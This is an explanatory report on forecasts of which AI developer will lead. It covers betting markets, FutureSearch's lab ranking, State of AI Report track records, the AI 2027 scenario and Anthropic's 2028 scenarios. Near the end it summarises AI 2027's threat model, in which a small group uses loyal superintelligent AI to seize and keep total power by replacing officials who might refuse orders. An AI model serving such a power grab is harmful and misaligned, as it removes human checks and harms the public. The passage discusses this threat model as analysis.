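The 20% and 30% are invented, but they illustrate how an outcome can be very unlikely even when its first step is likely. People disagree about both probabilities. Someone who thinks automated research will reliably widen a small lead might replace the 20% with 80%, which would raise the result to 18%. Someone who also thinks a company with a tenfold lead could easily outmanoeuvre governments would get a much higher result.

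A company could in principle dominate the economy without following this chain, with a private model that never appeared on a leaderboard. That possibility would add a little to the total probability.

### Forecasts of who leads on a given date

Questions about a single date are easier to check. In November 2025, Good Judgment Open asked forecasters who would lead Arena's chat ranking on 13 November 2026 (*Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first*, 2025). By January 2026, they gave Google a 41% chance, OpenAI 20%, xAI 14%, Anthropic 13%, a Chinese developer 10% and anyone else 2%.

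Google was first in mid-November, so the favourite won. A standard way to grade such a forecast is the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened. Zero is perfect and two is the worst possible. The January forecast scores

(1 − 0.41)² + 0.20² + 0.14² + 0.13² + 0.10² + 0.02² ≈ 0.44

Giving all six answers the same probability would have scored 0.83. The forecasters did clearly better, but a month earlier they had given Google, the right answer, 53%, and they then lowered that probability. One question is also far too few to judge them by.

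Google won, but Anthropic led for nearly eight months between the two dates, so even a perfect forecast of the final ranking would not have shown who led for most of the race.

Prices on betting markets also depend on the ranking the market uses. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (27 August 2026) described a market on the American exchange Kalshi about which company would top LiveBench's coding ranking on 31 December. Traders gave Anthropic close to a 60% chance. A panel of eight gave it 35% and OpenAI 36.7%, because seven of the eight thought a new OpenAI coding model could change the order. The leading scores were only two points apart. The panel also gave a 9.5% chance that a company without its own contract would come first, in which case every contract pays nothing.

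In mid-October, traders on another market, Polymarket, gave Google a 70% chance of having the best model at the end of that month, 商傳媒 reported. They gave Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1%, even though GPT-6 Astra had topped the ECI. Google did lead Arena's chat ranking at the end of October. But the 70% was a forecast about one ranking over two and a half weeks, so it isn't evidence that traders expected Google to dominate.

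OpenAI was the favourite in an older Manifold market, *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?*, but did not win. In April 2025 the market had OpenAI at 32%, Google at 17% and Anthropic at 14%, with the result left to the creator's judgement. At the end of that year Google led Arena's chat ranking, and FutureSearch thought Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was probably the best model overall. A favourite with a 32% chance should lose about two times in three, so OpenAI's loss doesn't show that the traders were wrong.

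### Picking the top developer of 2026

FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, written around the start of 2026, ranked five developers on five factors and then chose the one most likely to have the best AI at the end of the year. The last column below ranks the developers by Epoch AI's estimates of their computing power for December 2025, in place of FutureSearch's own ranking for that factor.

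| Developer | Models | Data | Computing power | Talent | Automated research | Average | Average with Epoch's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 | 4.6 |

Google had the best average, but FutureSearch gave more weight to talent and automated research and picked Anthropic. It placed Google and OpenAI joint second and thought OpenAI was unlikely to pull far ahead of the others.

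With less than a month of the year left, the pick looks good because Anthropic leads more of the main rankings than any other developer. But Google leads in chat, OpenAI leads on GDPx, and FutureSearch set no rule for deciding the winner, so another judge could reasonably call it a tie.

The forecast did well despite a poor estimate of computing power. FutureSearch ranked xAI second and OpenAI fourth, whereas Epoch ranked OpenAI first and xAI last. With Epoch's order, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have the same average rank. An equal-weighted ranking would then have been better at predicting the close three-way race than at predicting the winner.

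### How well did older forecasts do?

The yearly *State of AI Report* has the longest record of scored forecasts. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts since 2018. None of the 69 predicted that one AI developer would pull far ahead of the rest. Two of the hits were about followers catching up: an open-weight rival overtaking OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests, and a Chinese developer taking first place on a major leaderboard.

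That second hit is doubtful. The report counted it because Kimi K3 led Arena's web development board in July 2026. But State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* had set a stricter test before the result was known. The win had to cover broad ability and survive routine updates, and "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar". The forecast missed by that standard. Counting it as a miss would lower the overall hit rate only from 48% to 46%, but it would reverse the conclusion about China's position.

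Another of the report's forecasts failed because it was too early. In 2021, the report predicted that Anthropic would become a third major centre of AGI research within a year, and in 2022 it marked this as a miss. By late 2026, Anthropic was one of the three leading developers.

In May 2023, dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023) opened the Metaculus question *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* to forecast whether the field would shrink. In November 2025 the forecast was six. The five American developers in Epoch's table and one leading Chinese company would make six, though a stricter definition of "frontier" would give three or four. Since only weeks remained, the forecasters were mostly counting companies that already existed. On a related question, 33 forecasters estimated how many new developers would reach the leading group within two years of their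 founding before 2030. They gave 45% to two or three and 41% to none or one, so they thought it quite likely that newcomers could still join the leading group.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast AI improves. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey of AI experts and experienced forecasters by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the test. That test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, and other models had already solved three of those between them.

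This error could mean that the 5% for economic dominance is too low, because very fast progress makes it easier to turn a short lead into a large gap in ability. But the experts underestimated all the leading developers, so their error is only weak evidence about the gap between first and second. Forecasts that followers would soon catch up have failed too, as Dborin's forecast for open-weight models probably did on 3 December 2026.

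### AI 2027

A scenario is a forecast that describes one possible future in detail, usually without a probability, to show how events could lead to one another. Every added detail makes the exact story less likely. If a scenario makes ten independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 11%. Checking a scenario's main assumptions is therefore more useful than asking whether the whole story came true.

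The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and others published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, and its lead grows because it has the best such AI and uses it first.

The initial lead in this scenario is too small to count as dominance. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model three months ahead of its rival has a time horizon about 1.8 times as long, and a model nine months ahead has one about 5.7 times as long. Both are less than tenfold, so the scenario depends on automated research to widen the lead.

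Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that even a three-month lead could matter, because a country that gets superintelligence first has a strong reason to use it at once. A country that expects to be second has an equally strong reason to prevent this. If both sides saw this coming, they might make a deal instead.

Events up to December 2026 fit some of the assumptions better than others.

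| Assumption in *AI 2027* | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research at the leading company | METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast, and thought AI was the main cause |
| One American company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | Anthropic and OpenAI were tied on the ECI, and leads at the top typically lasted about seven weeks |
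| China is a few months behind | Chinese models were about three months behind on public tests and probably six to ten on private ones |
| The leader trains public models with 10^27 operations, then builds data centres for 10^28 | Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 |

The second row matters most to whether a single model will dominate. *AI 2027*, which uses a fictional leading company to avoid singling out a real one, predicted that the gaps between companies would widen as the advantage of access to the newest models compounded. The acceleration has arrived, but so far no clear gap has opened between the top companies. However, the measurements cover only public models, and the acceleration began in late 2025, so it may not have had time to separate the companies.

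The authors have published several revisions of their forecasts for the automated coder, a milestone reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland, another author, moved his by a similar amount.

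The AI Futures Project team also graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, and one of the least accurate was how much AI was speeding up research. They estimated that the speed-up in late 2025 was about what they had thought it was at the start of that year. Part of the error came from overestimating the starting point, because they published the scenario before METR's study of AI-assisted programmers found that AI could slow people down. AI companies' revenue, by contrast, was higher than the scenario predicted, as one of its authors pointed out in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts.

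These revisions change when the authors expect automated research, but not how large an advantage they expect the leader to have. *AI 2027* is not independent of every other forecast here, because FutureSearch's staff co-wrote its timeline forecast.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* describes two futures for the contest between democracies and China. In one, the democracies have a commanding lead by 2028. Anthropic thinks this requires tighter controls on chips, action against Chinese companies that distil American models, and faster adoption of AI in democratic countries. In the other, China competes close to the frontier because governments either loosen the controls or don't build on the existing lead.

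Anthropic attaches no probabilities to these futures, and it has a commercial interest in the first. The policies would hold back its Chinese competitors, protect its models from imitation and help it sell them abroad. That doesn't make its reasoning wrong, but the two scenarios leave out some possibilities that complicate its argument. China might stay close despite tighter controls, for example by finding more efficient methods. It might also fall far behind without tighter controls if automated research in America accelerated enough.

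Neither scenario has a single dominant model, and a commanding American lead could belong to one company or to several. Which of these happens hardly affects Anthropic's argument about China, but it greatly affects who holds power inside the leading country.

*AI 2027* agrees with Anthropic that a narrow lead over China creates pressure to neglect safety. But it also warns that a few people in control of superintelligent AI could seize total power and keep it, because loyal AI systems would replace the officials and soldiers who might otherwise refuse to obey. In its scenario, a small committee oversees the leading project. A wider lead over China would give the committee more time to test its AI, but would also leave fewer rivals able to stop the committee.
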